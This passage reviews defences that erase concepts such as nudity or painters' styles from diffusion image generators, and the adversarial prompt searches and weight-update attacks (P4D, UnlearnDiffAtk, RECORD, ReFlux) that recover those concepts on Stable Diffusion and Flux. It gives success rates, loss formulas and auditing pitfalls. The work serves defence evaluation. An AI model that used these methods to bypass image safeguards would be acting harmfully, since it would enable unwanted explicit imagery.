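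Yin and colleagues propose their own defence, S-GRACE, which also edits the text encoder. A language model supplies words related to the concept, and each training attack starts from a random selection of them instead of a random vector. S-GRACE uses 32 attack prompts, compared with AdvUnlearn's 1,000, and reportedly cuts training time by 90%. The attack success rate for nudity was 45.07% with 16 attack prompts, 12.68% with 32 and 11.97% with 64.

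They argue that erasure works better when the attacks used in training are closer to typical prompts for the concept. Their results for nudity fit this perfectly across five defences. Their results for Van Gogh's style don't, because Receler was trained on the attacks farthest from typical prompts, yet the attack success rate against it was still 0%.

AEGIS (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits the denoiser. It optimizes a vector meant to represent the center of the concept, including its synonyms, and steers the model away from the prediction for that vector, whereas ESD uses the prediction for the concept's name. To protect other images, AEGIS penalizes the distance between the new weights and the original ones, so it needs no list of harmless prompts.

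*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. It runs the model on a prompt with the concept and on an unrelated prompt, and looks for internal activations that respond more strongly to the concept. Whenever the model later generates an image, ActErase replaces those activations with averages from the unrelated prompt.

The table gives the reported success rates in percent and, for the nudity test, the FID of the original and edited models. The figures for RACE, and those for AdvUnlearn under P4D on Van Gogh's style and churches, are from Yin and colleagues.

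| Defence | Nudity, P4D | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, P4D | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | Church, P4D | Church, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 19.72 | 21.13 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16.70, 19.34 |
| RACE | 49 | 47 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 38 | 14.05, 16.05 |
| S-GRACE | 14.79 | 12.68 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14.05, 15.01 |
| AEGIS | 12.06 | 8.45 | 36 | 12 | 28 | 6 | 16.70, 17.43 |
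| ActErase | 0.06 | 0.00 | – | – | – | – | 17.00, 16.65 |

S-GRACE has the clearest protocol. Yin and colleagues used 142 prompts for nudity and 50 for each style or object, and both attacks added three tokens before a style prompt and five before any other. They counted an image as nudity if NudeNet detected any of its nine exposed-body classes at a threshold of 0.45, which is a strict test for a defence. S-GRACE was much less effective on broad concepts, where UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 37.62% of violence prompts and 73.47% of illegal-activity prompts.

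AEGIS's rates for nudity are consistent with a test of 141 or 142 prompts. In comparing AEGIS with AdvUnlearn, Li and colleagues took AdvUnlearn's attack success rate (64.79%) from the version that edits the denoiser, but its FID from the version that edits the text encoder. Compared with the published rates for the text-encoder version, AEGIS is better on nudity, equal on churches and worse on Van Gogh's style. AEGIS was also less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity for 26.76% of prompts and Van Gogh's style for 28%.

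In the same paper's table for Van Gogh's style, three of the baselines have exactly the same P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rates as three others, probably because of a copying error. This makes the ranking of the baselines unreliable but doesn't affect AEGIS's own figures.

ActErase's near-zero rates are the hardest to interpret. The ActErase paper lists ESD at only 27.18% under UnlearnDiffAtk, while the papers on AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and AEGIS list it at 73% to 80%, so the ActErase test was probably milder. A fixed list of old attack prompts or a different scoring rule could explain this. ActErase's 0.06% under P4D is also odd, because several other rates in that row fit a test of 103 images, in which one success would be almost 1%. If someone entered a fraction instead of a percentage, the true rate could be about 6%.

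Like SLD, ActErase leaves the weights unchanged, so its replacement step may hamper the search in the same way as SLD's safety guidance. An auditor should run the search both with and without this step, then test the resulting prompts on the full defence.

### One defence in four tests

STEREO searches for inputs that recover the concept, then trains the model against them. Four papers tested it on nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk and reported attack success rates from 0% to 31%. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these tests but measures image quality differently, so its FID columns are empty.

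| Test | P4D (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | FID, original model | FID, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 29.58 | 30.99 | 14.05 | 15.70 |
| Li and colleagues | 45.77 | 14.08 | 16.70 | 18.27 |
| Chatthee and colleagues | – | 8 | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 3.88 | 0.00 | 17.00 | 25.96 |

The copy with the lowest success rates also has by far the worst FID relative to its original model. That edit may have been stronger, although the test may have been milder. The original models' FIDs also differ, partly because the tests used different numbers of images and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. FIDs from different papers are therefore hardly comparable.

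Chatthee and colleagues also tested SuMa, which they describe as designed for robustness. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 83% of prompts against it, not far below the 92% against ESD. They combined SuMa's code with part of STEREO's, so their version may differ from the original.

### RECORD against AdvUnlearn

Low attack success rates under P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk could mean that prompts can no longer make an AdvUnlearn model produce the erased concept, or only that those two searches can't find the prompts that do. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* used RECORD, which replaces a prompt's tokens one at a time, to test the weights that AdvUnlearn's developers released. The figures are percentages of 500 images.

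| Concept | No attack | P4D, 64 tokens | UnlearnDiffAtk, 64 tokens | RECORD, 16 tokens | RECORD, 32 tokens | RECORD, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 33.0 |
| Church | 1.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Garbage truck | 0.2 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 50.0 |
| Parachute | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 35.6 |
| Nudity | 38.4 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 39.2 |

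RECORD found prompts that produced churches in more than half of the images. An auditor who had used only UnlearnDiffAtk would have concluded that the model could hardly draw churches, whatever the prompt.

The results for nudity are less clear. With 64 tokens, RECORD produced only four more images with nudity than no attack did, so the search added almost nothing. With 32 tokens, the gain is 13 percentage points, but part of that could be chance because there were only 50 prompts. The drop at 64 tokens probably reflects a weakness of the search rather than resistance to long prompts. The 38.4% rate is a clear failure of the erasure as measured by this paper's classifier, which found nudity in 87.6% of the original model's images.

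With 64 tokens, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also did badly on ESD, which had no special training, so the contrast between 2.8% and 33.0% for Van Gogh's style does not by itself show that AdvUnlearn had learned to block one kind of attack. A fairer check is how much AdvUnlearn improves on ESD under each search. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results for UnlearnDiffAtk, with its usual short prefix, and the 64-token results for RECORD. The UnlearnDiffAtk rates are percentages of prompts and the RECORD rates are percentages of images, so rates are comparable only within the same search.

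| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD | UnlearnDiffAtk on AdvUnlearn | RECORD on ESD | RECORD on AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36 | 2 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Church | 60 | 6 | 75.2 | 57.0 |
| Garbage truck | 26 | 8 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| Parachute | 58 | 14 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| Nudity | 73.24 | 21.13 | 70.6 | 39.2 |

In the standard test, UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack's success rate for churches was 90% lower against AdvUnlearn than against ESD. RECORD's success rate for churches was only 24% lower against AdvUnlearn, and its rate for garbage trucks was higher than against ESD. AdvUnlearn's training did help against RECORD for Van Gogh's style and nudity, but much less than it helped against UnlearnDiffAtk.

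The likely reason is that AdvUnlearn trained against a vector placed before the concept's name, and UnlearnDiffAtk also adds its tokens before the original prompt. The same prompts also often do well under both attacks' losses, although Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an unseen attack because its loss differs from the one used in training. One of their experiments supports this explanation. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 21.13% when the training attack was a prefix, 36.63% when it replaced the concept's prompt, and 45.07% when it was added to the prompt's vectors. RECORD starts from random tokens and can end up far from the concept's name, in a part of the prompt space that AdvUnlearn's training may never have reached.

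Soft prompts had already exposed some of the weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried Pham and colleagues' Textual Inversion attack on AdvUnlearn and recovered Van Gogh's style for 28% of prompts, churches for 36% and garbage trucks for 44%. They found this unsurprising, since a vector that doesn't have to match a real token can learn to represent things the model never saw in training. That explanation is much less convincing for RECORD's results, because its prompts consist of real tokens.

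AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so a soft prompt inserted after the encoder bypasses the defense and is not a fair test of it. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports success rates of 92.8% for Van Gogh's style and 96.6% for churches with such vectors, using the true-noise loss. A working vector must exist, because the original encoder's output for the concept's name is one. Yet the same search succeeded on only 46.6% of images for parachutes, so even a soft-prompt search can miss a solution that exists.

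No single attack is always the strongest. On AdvUnlearn, Textual Inversion succeeded more often than UnlearnDiffAtk. On a defence called DUO, Chatthee and colleagues found the reverse, with success rates of 1% for Textual Inversion and 47% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Auditors should therefore test a trained defence with at least one search that differs in form from the attack used in training. Changing only the loss alters the search slightly, while starting from random tokens, varying the prompt length or rewriting the whole prompt, as BEAP does, alters it more.

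### The value of making recovery harder

A defender can reply that security measures rarely stop every attack and are still useful if they make attacks take longer. Chatthee and colleagues report the average time UnlearnDiffAtk spent on each nudity prompt. Dividing that time by the success rate gives roughly how long the attack takes to find one working prompt.

| Erased model | No attack (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Minutes per prompt | Minutes per working prompt |
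|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26 | 92 | 9.89 | 11 |
| SuMa | 16 | 83 | 11.80 | 14 |
| DUO | 2 | 47 | 13.45 | 29 |
| STEREO | 0 | 8 | 14.74 | 184 |

By this measure, a working prompt took about 17 times as much effort to find against STEREO as against ESD, even though the average time rose by only half. RECORD also needed much more computing than UnlearnDiffAtk to get its results on AdvUnlearn. By the earlier count of denoiser passes, its 16-token search takes about 15 times as much, and its 64-token search about 60 times as much.

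This helps somewhat against casual misuse, and it gives a developer more time to notice an attack on a hosted service. But once someone finds a working prompt, they can publish it, and others can use it without repeating the search. The estimate also applies to a particular search, and a better one could take less computation. When the weights are public, an attacker can also skip the search, for example by putting back the text encoder that AdvUnlearn replaced.

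An increase in the compute needed for the search is worth reporting in an audit alongside the success rate. It supports a claim that the concept is harder to recover with a given method and budget, but not that the concept is gone.

### Low success rates from damaged images

A low attack success rate can mean that erasure has damaged the model's ability to generate images. A model that returned a gray square for every prompt, for example, would have a success rate of 0% under any attack. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate for nudity of 7.04% on ScissorHands, a third of AdvUnlearn's, but its FID was 128.53 and its images looked much alike whatever the prompt. EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, reached 2.11% with an FID of 233.31.

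ScissorHands damaged image quality less when it erased objects, but the damage was still large. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches for 6% of prompts on both ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn, but AdvUnlearn's image quality was much better, with an FID of 18.06 compared with 68.02 for ScissorHands. Even RECORD recovered churches in only 8.6% of ScissorHands' images. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* attributes the low rates on ScissorHands to its loss of image quality, although ScissorHands may also have removed some of the concept.

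Two of the newer defences can produce the same effect without their safeguards. When Yin and colleagues removed either of the two terms that keep S-GRACE's text encoder close to its original behavior, the success rate fell to 0% for nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, and the FID rose to between 87 and 183. ActErase has a threshold that controls how many activations it replaces. At the recommended setting, 1.9% of images still contained nudity and the FID was 16.65. A higher threshold lowered that share to 0.42% and raised the FID to 55.09.

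Papers that publish a success rate should therefore also report quality measures for the same copy of the model. These are usually FID and CLIP score, and the original model's values on the same prompts and number of images should accompany them. Both measures can still miss damage to particular concepts. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a UCE model with tench erased had an FID of 17.68, close to the original model's 17.00, but a classifier recognized only 64.36% of the other objects the model was asked to draw. When AdaVD, which alters the model's attention values during generation, erased churches, the classifier recognized all the other objects, but the FID was 166.26.

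Chatthee and colleagues use CMMD, which compares the erased model's images with the original model's for the same prompts. They prefer it to FID because it is more stable and agrees better with human judgment. Textual Inversion had similar success rates for nudity against STEREO (4%) and DUO (1%), but STEREO's CMMD was 139.47 and DUO's was 6.44, so by this measure DUO changed the model's images far less.

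They also test closely related concepts separately, for example by checking whether a model that has lost one painter's style can still imitate others. An auditor of a Van Gogh erasure could generate images in the styles of Monet and Picasso, along with ordinary photos, and compare them with the original model's. The auditor could also examine the images from failed attacks. Zhang and colleagues show that AdvUnlearn generates a parking lot for the prompt "garbage truck in a parking lot", which suggests that it lost the truck and kept the rest of the prompt. If the attack prompts produce only noise or the same blurred texture, the low success rate may reflect damage to the model more than erasure of the concept.

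## Testing flow-matching models such as Flux

Almost all attack results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models. Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity instead of noise and use a transformer instead of a convolutional U-Net. They also encode the prompt with T5, a language-model encoder, in addition to CLIP. The attack losses are easy to adapt to these models, but the published results are hard to reconcile. Reported success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk on copies of Flux from which ESD had erased nudity range from 0% to 76%.

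### The losses with velocities

A flow-matching model mixes the clean latent $z$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line:

$$z_s = (1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (the clean latent) to 1 (pure noise). As $s$ grows, the latent moves at a constant velocity, $\epsilon - z$, which the model learns to predict from the noisy latent, the prompt and $s$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity.

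Write $v_\theta$ for the original model's prediction and $v_{\theta'}$ for the erased model's. UnlearnDiffAtk's loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert (\epsilon - z) - v_{\theta'}(z_s, c_{P^*}, s) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

and P4D's becomes

$$\lVert v_\theta(z_s, c_P, s) - v_{\theta'}(z_s, c_{P^*}, s) \rVert_2^2$$

The earlier relation between the two losses still holds, with $\epsilon - z$ in place of $\epsilon$.

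A predicted velocity $v$ also implies a noise prediction, $\hat\epsilon = z_s + (1-s)\,v$, so the two kinds of error are proportional:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon \rVert_2^2 = (1-s)^2\, \lVert (\epsilon - z) - v \rVert_2^2$$

For example, if the clean latent is the single number 2, the noise is −1 and $s = 0.5$, then the noisy latent is 0.5 and the true velocity is −3. A predicted velocity of −2.6 implies noise of −0.8, so the squared error is 0.16 for the velocity and 0.04 for the noise.

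For any one noisy latent, the velocity error and the error in the implied noise rank prompts in the same order. Across noise levels, the velocity loss gives more weight to noisier latents. The same error in the implied noise counts 4 times as much at $s = 0.5$, and 100 times as much at $s = 0.9$, as it does at $s = 0$. An auditor who adapts a search to Flux should therefore report which noise levels the search samples.

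Developers have adapted ESD in the same way. *EraseAnything++* (2026), which proposes an erasure method for Flux and for video generators, trains the velocity for the concept's prompt towards

$$v_\theta(z_s, \varnothing, s) - \eta\,\big[v_\theta(z_s, c, s) - v_\theta(z_s, \varnothing, s)\big]$$

At the paper's setting of $\eta = 2$, a perfectly trained edit would give the original prompt nine times the P4D loss of an empty prompt, by the same calculation as for Stable Diffusion.

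### A different network and text encoder

Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. It joins the text and image vectors into one sequence, and its attention layers update both. ESD-x and UCE edit cross-attention weights, so they have no exact counterpart on Flux, and anyone adapting them must choose which weights to edit. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that training the value weights was numerically unstable, so they adapted ESD and Concept Ablation to train the query and key weights instead. Two papers that report results for "ESD on Flux" may therefore have tested quite different edits.

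T5 learned from text alone, whereas CLIP learned to match captions with images. Jiang and colleagues took 50 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned nudity, averaged the differences between the paired prompts' vectors, and looked for the words closest to that average. These included "nude" and "naked" with CLIP, but were words such as "matter", "taking" and "according" with T5. This is a serious problem for Ring-A-Bell, which relies on such an average to find its prompts. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk don't need one, because their gradients come from the image model's predictions.

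The best position for the added tokens may also be different with T5. In T5's encoder, unlike CLIP's, each token can affect the vectors of tokens both before and after it, so a suffix can also change the encoding of the original prompt.

Flux still uses CLIP, but only to produce a single vector that summarizes the prompt. Jiang and colleagues report that optimizing the CLIP embeddings had little effect on the image. However, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), which proposes an erasure method called BLOCK, found that effective removal required editing the CLIP path too. A search that changes only the T5 input therefore doesn't quite test a typed prompt, which goes through both encoders. Before generating the final images, the auditor should convert the optimized tokens to text and pass that text through both.

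### Why the search takes longer

Jiang and colleagues report that optimizing one prompt on Flux can take more than 20 minutes. They attribute this to the size of T5's output, which can reach 256 × 4,096 numbers, nearly 18 times the size of CLIP's 77 × 768 output.

That is probably only part of the reason. A short prefix changes only a few tokens, and T5's vocabulary is smaller than CLIP's (32,100 tokens compared with 49,408). The image model itself is a larger burden because Flux has about 12 billion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser, and every gradient has to pass through the whole model and then through T5.

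The published times don't measure the slowdown directly. UnlearnDiffAtk took about 26 minutes per I2P prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on an older GPU. Tae and colleagues report that their prompt searches took up to about 52 minutes each. Neither study gives the number of updates in its Flux searches, so we can't calculate how long one update took.

P4D's second model also takes more memory here, since each copy of Flux needs about 24 GB for its weights alone at 16-bit precision. Storing the original model's predictions in advance avoids keeping both copies in GPU memory, and Tae and colleagues did this for their own attack on Flux.

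### The ReFlux study and its control

In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues published ReFlux, an attack that updates the erased model's weights. They compared it with UnlearnDiffAtk on 109 nudity prompts from I2P, using Flux.1-dev and NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for Flux, and ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the concept. The figures are success rates in percent.

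| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Original Flux | 44.04 | 100.00 |
| ESD, $\eta = 1$ | 21.10 | 76.14 |
| ESD, $\eta = 3$ | 14.67 | 70.64 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.11 | 85.32 |
| EraseAnything | 29.35 | 82.57 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09 | 64.22 |

The first row is a control, the original model with nothing erased. There, the attack raised the number of successful prompts from 48 to 109, a gain of 61. On ESD with $\eta = 1$, it raised the number from 23 to 83, a gain of 60. Much of the attack's effect was therefore to push Flux towards nudity on prompts where even the original model had not produced it. Without the control, all 60 extra successes on ESD would look like nudity that had been erased and then recovered.

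Compared with the control, ESD lowered the number of successful prompts by 25 without an attack and by 26 with one.

Such a control matters especially for Flux because the original model often produces no nudity on these prompts. *SafeRoPE* (2026) found that the unprotected Flux.1-dev produced unsafe content for only 10.3% of 854 I2P prompts. Jiang and colleagues got a higher rate partly because they selected prompts with a high nudity score.

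Some of the successes may also be false alarms. Jiang and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk often produces distorted images on Flux, with grid patterns or a collapsed structure. On Flux.1-schnell, a faster version with the same architecture, they found that NudeNet often flagged such images as nude. They don't say how many of the flagged images were distorted, so we can't correct the 76.14%.

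Repeated tries could also explain part of the 100%, if an image from any iteration could count as a success. The study has no random-text control to show how much the gradients contributed.

The attack also worked on everyday things such as cars, shoes and dogs. Jiang and colleagues used CLIP to judge the images, and the score rose from 49.3% to 98.6% on Concept Ablation and from 25.4% to 92.8% on EraseAnything. They give no rates for the original Flux in this test.

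### Much lower rates in a later study

Tae and colleagues ran both searches on Flux.1-dev in September 2026, with the same nudity prompts and scoring as in their Stable Diffusion tests. The figures below are percentages of images under their strict count. The original model scored 19.65%.

| Erased model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.51 | 0.00 | 13.33 |
| EraseAnything | 10.18 | 23.86 | 23.16 |
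| Concept Ablation | 18.60 | 23.86 | 17.19 |
| ConceptPrune | 9.47 | 24.21 | 16.84 |
| MACE | 2.11 | 13.33 | 3.51 |

P4D's rate on ESD was 13.33%, about two thirds of the original model's rate and almost four times ESD's rate without an attack. UnlearnDiffAtk's rate on ESD was 0.00%, but it raised the rate on the other four erased models in the table.

UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D both needed new code for Flux. For UnlearnDiffAtk, Tae and colleagues placed the adversarial tokens before the original prompt in the T5 input and replaced the noise target with a velocity target. They describe their P4D as the same reimplementation with P4D's method of choosing tokens, which leaves unclear whether it used the original model's predictions. If it didn't, the gap between 0.00% and 13.33% would reflect the token search rather than the choice of loss.

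### What could explain the conflict

The strict count explains only a small part of the gap. Under the permissive count, both searches reached 16.84% on ESD, below the 23.86% without an attack. That no-attack rate is close to the 21.10% in the ReFlux study, so the two ESD models behaved similarly before the attack.

The style tests are more informative. The figures are top-3 success rates in percent, from 50 prompts per painter in both studies.

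| Erased model and painter | Study | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything, Picasso | Jiang and colleagues | 14 | 62 | 50 |
| EraseAnything, Picasso | Tae and colleagues | 12 | 68 | 50 |
| EraseAnything, Van Gogh | Jiang and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| EraseAnything, Van Gogh | Tae and colleagues | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| ESD, Picasso | Jiang and colleagues | 10 | 82 | 84 |
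| ESD, Picasso | Tae and colleagues | 12 | 24 | 38 |
| ESD, Van Gogh | Jiang and colleagues | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| ESD, Van Gogh | Tae and colleagues | 0 | 14 | 6 |

The studies agree fairly well on EraseAnything, which suggests that the newer versions of the searches are not simply broken. They disagree on ESD, especially for Picasso, which may be because they edited the model differently. Jiang and colleagues trained only query and key weights, whereas Tae and colleagues used ESD's own Flux trainer without changes.

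Different edits can't explain all of the gap for nudity, because the studies also disagree on EraseAnything. Against it, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 82.57% in the ReFlux study and 26.67% in the later one, even under the permissive count. This suggests a cause specific to the nudity tests. The first figure may have been raised by NudeNet flagging distorted images by mistake, or by many tries per prompt.

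The later figure could be too low. ReFlux reached 86.24% on ESD in its developers' test but 25.61% in Tae and colleagues' test, again under the permissive count. ReFlux updates weights instead of searching for tokens, so problems with adapting a token search to T5 can't explain its drop. The two versions of ReFlux may differ, since Tae and colleagues describe it as training on real pictures, while Jiang and colleagues trained it on generated ones.

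Eleven of P4D's twelve nudity rates on Flux show the same numerical pattern as Tae and colleagues' Stable Diffusion results. The pattern suggests that each test may have used only 30 different images. If so, UnlearnDiffAtk's 0.00% would mean no successes in 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

The most useful next test would be to run both versions of UnlearnDiffAtk on the same ESD weights and prompts, and have people check the flagged images.

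### Other published figures

Other papers don't settle the disagreement. *EraseAnything++* lists UnlearnDiffAtk rates of 76.14% and 70.64% for two versions of ESD, but these are identical to the ReFlux study's figures and were probably copied from it. It also lists an UnlearnDiffAtk rate of 71.55% for the older EraseAnything, but that is the ReFlux study's figure for a different attack.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* reports a 29.19% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk on the original Flux, while Jiang and colleagues found 100%. Since the attack usually failed in that test even without erasure, a low rate on an erased Flux is weak evidence of robustness. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 63.74% on the original model and 52.76% on the model erased with UCE, and P4D reached 67.34% and 41.15%. The paper doesn't explain how either attack was adapted, and it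 calls P4D a "benchmark", so the P4D results may come from a fixed list of old prompts.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports attack success rates of 71.31% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 37.43% for P4D on an ESD-erased Flux.1-schnell. These rates appear to be the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected after erasure divided by the number it detected before. On ordinary I2P prompts, for example, detections fell from 602 to 419, which the paper reports as an attack success rate of 69.60%. A rate of 71.31% would then mean that the erased model produced 71.31% as many detections as the original, not that 71.31% of attack prompts worked.

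### Updating the weights once per concept

ReFlux, by Jiang and colleagues, and Concept Score Relearning, by Tae and colleagues, briefly update the erased model's weights instead of running a search for each prompt. ReFlux trains a 3.57 MB add-on for 200 steps, mainly to restore attention from image regions to the concept's words. Concept Score Relearning uses the original model as a guide to train the erased model to respond to the concept's name again. After either update, the tester can use ordinary prompts.

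At 20 minutes each, searches for 109 prompts take about 36 GPU-hours. Concept Score Relearning takes about five minutes per concept on Flux, and Jiang and colleagues need about half a minute to generate each image, so testing all 109 prompts with one image each would take about an hour.

A prompt search tests the erased model as released, while a weight update tests how easily more training can restore the concept. That training can reteach the model what it had lost.

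Concept Score Relearning raised ESD's strict nudity rate to 33.33%, above the original model's 19.65%, so the update did more than undo the erasure. Its default target triples the effect of the concept's name. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, this target gave a rate of 38.25%, while matching the original model's predictions gave 10.88%.

Tae and colleagues also replaced the training pictures of the concept with landscapes, and the rate fell from 38.25% to 2.81%. The update evidently depends on relevant pictures, but this result doesn't show how much of the concept survived in the erased model. A better control would apply the same update to a model that had never learned the concept. If that model needed much more training to reach the same rate, the erased model had probably kept something useful.
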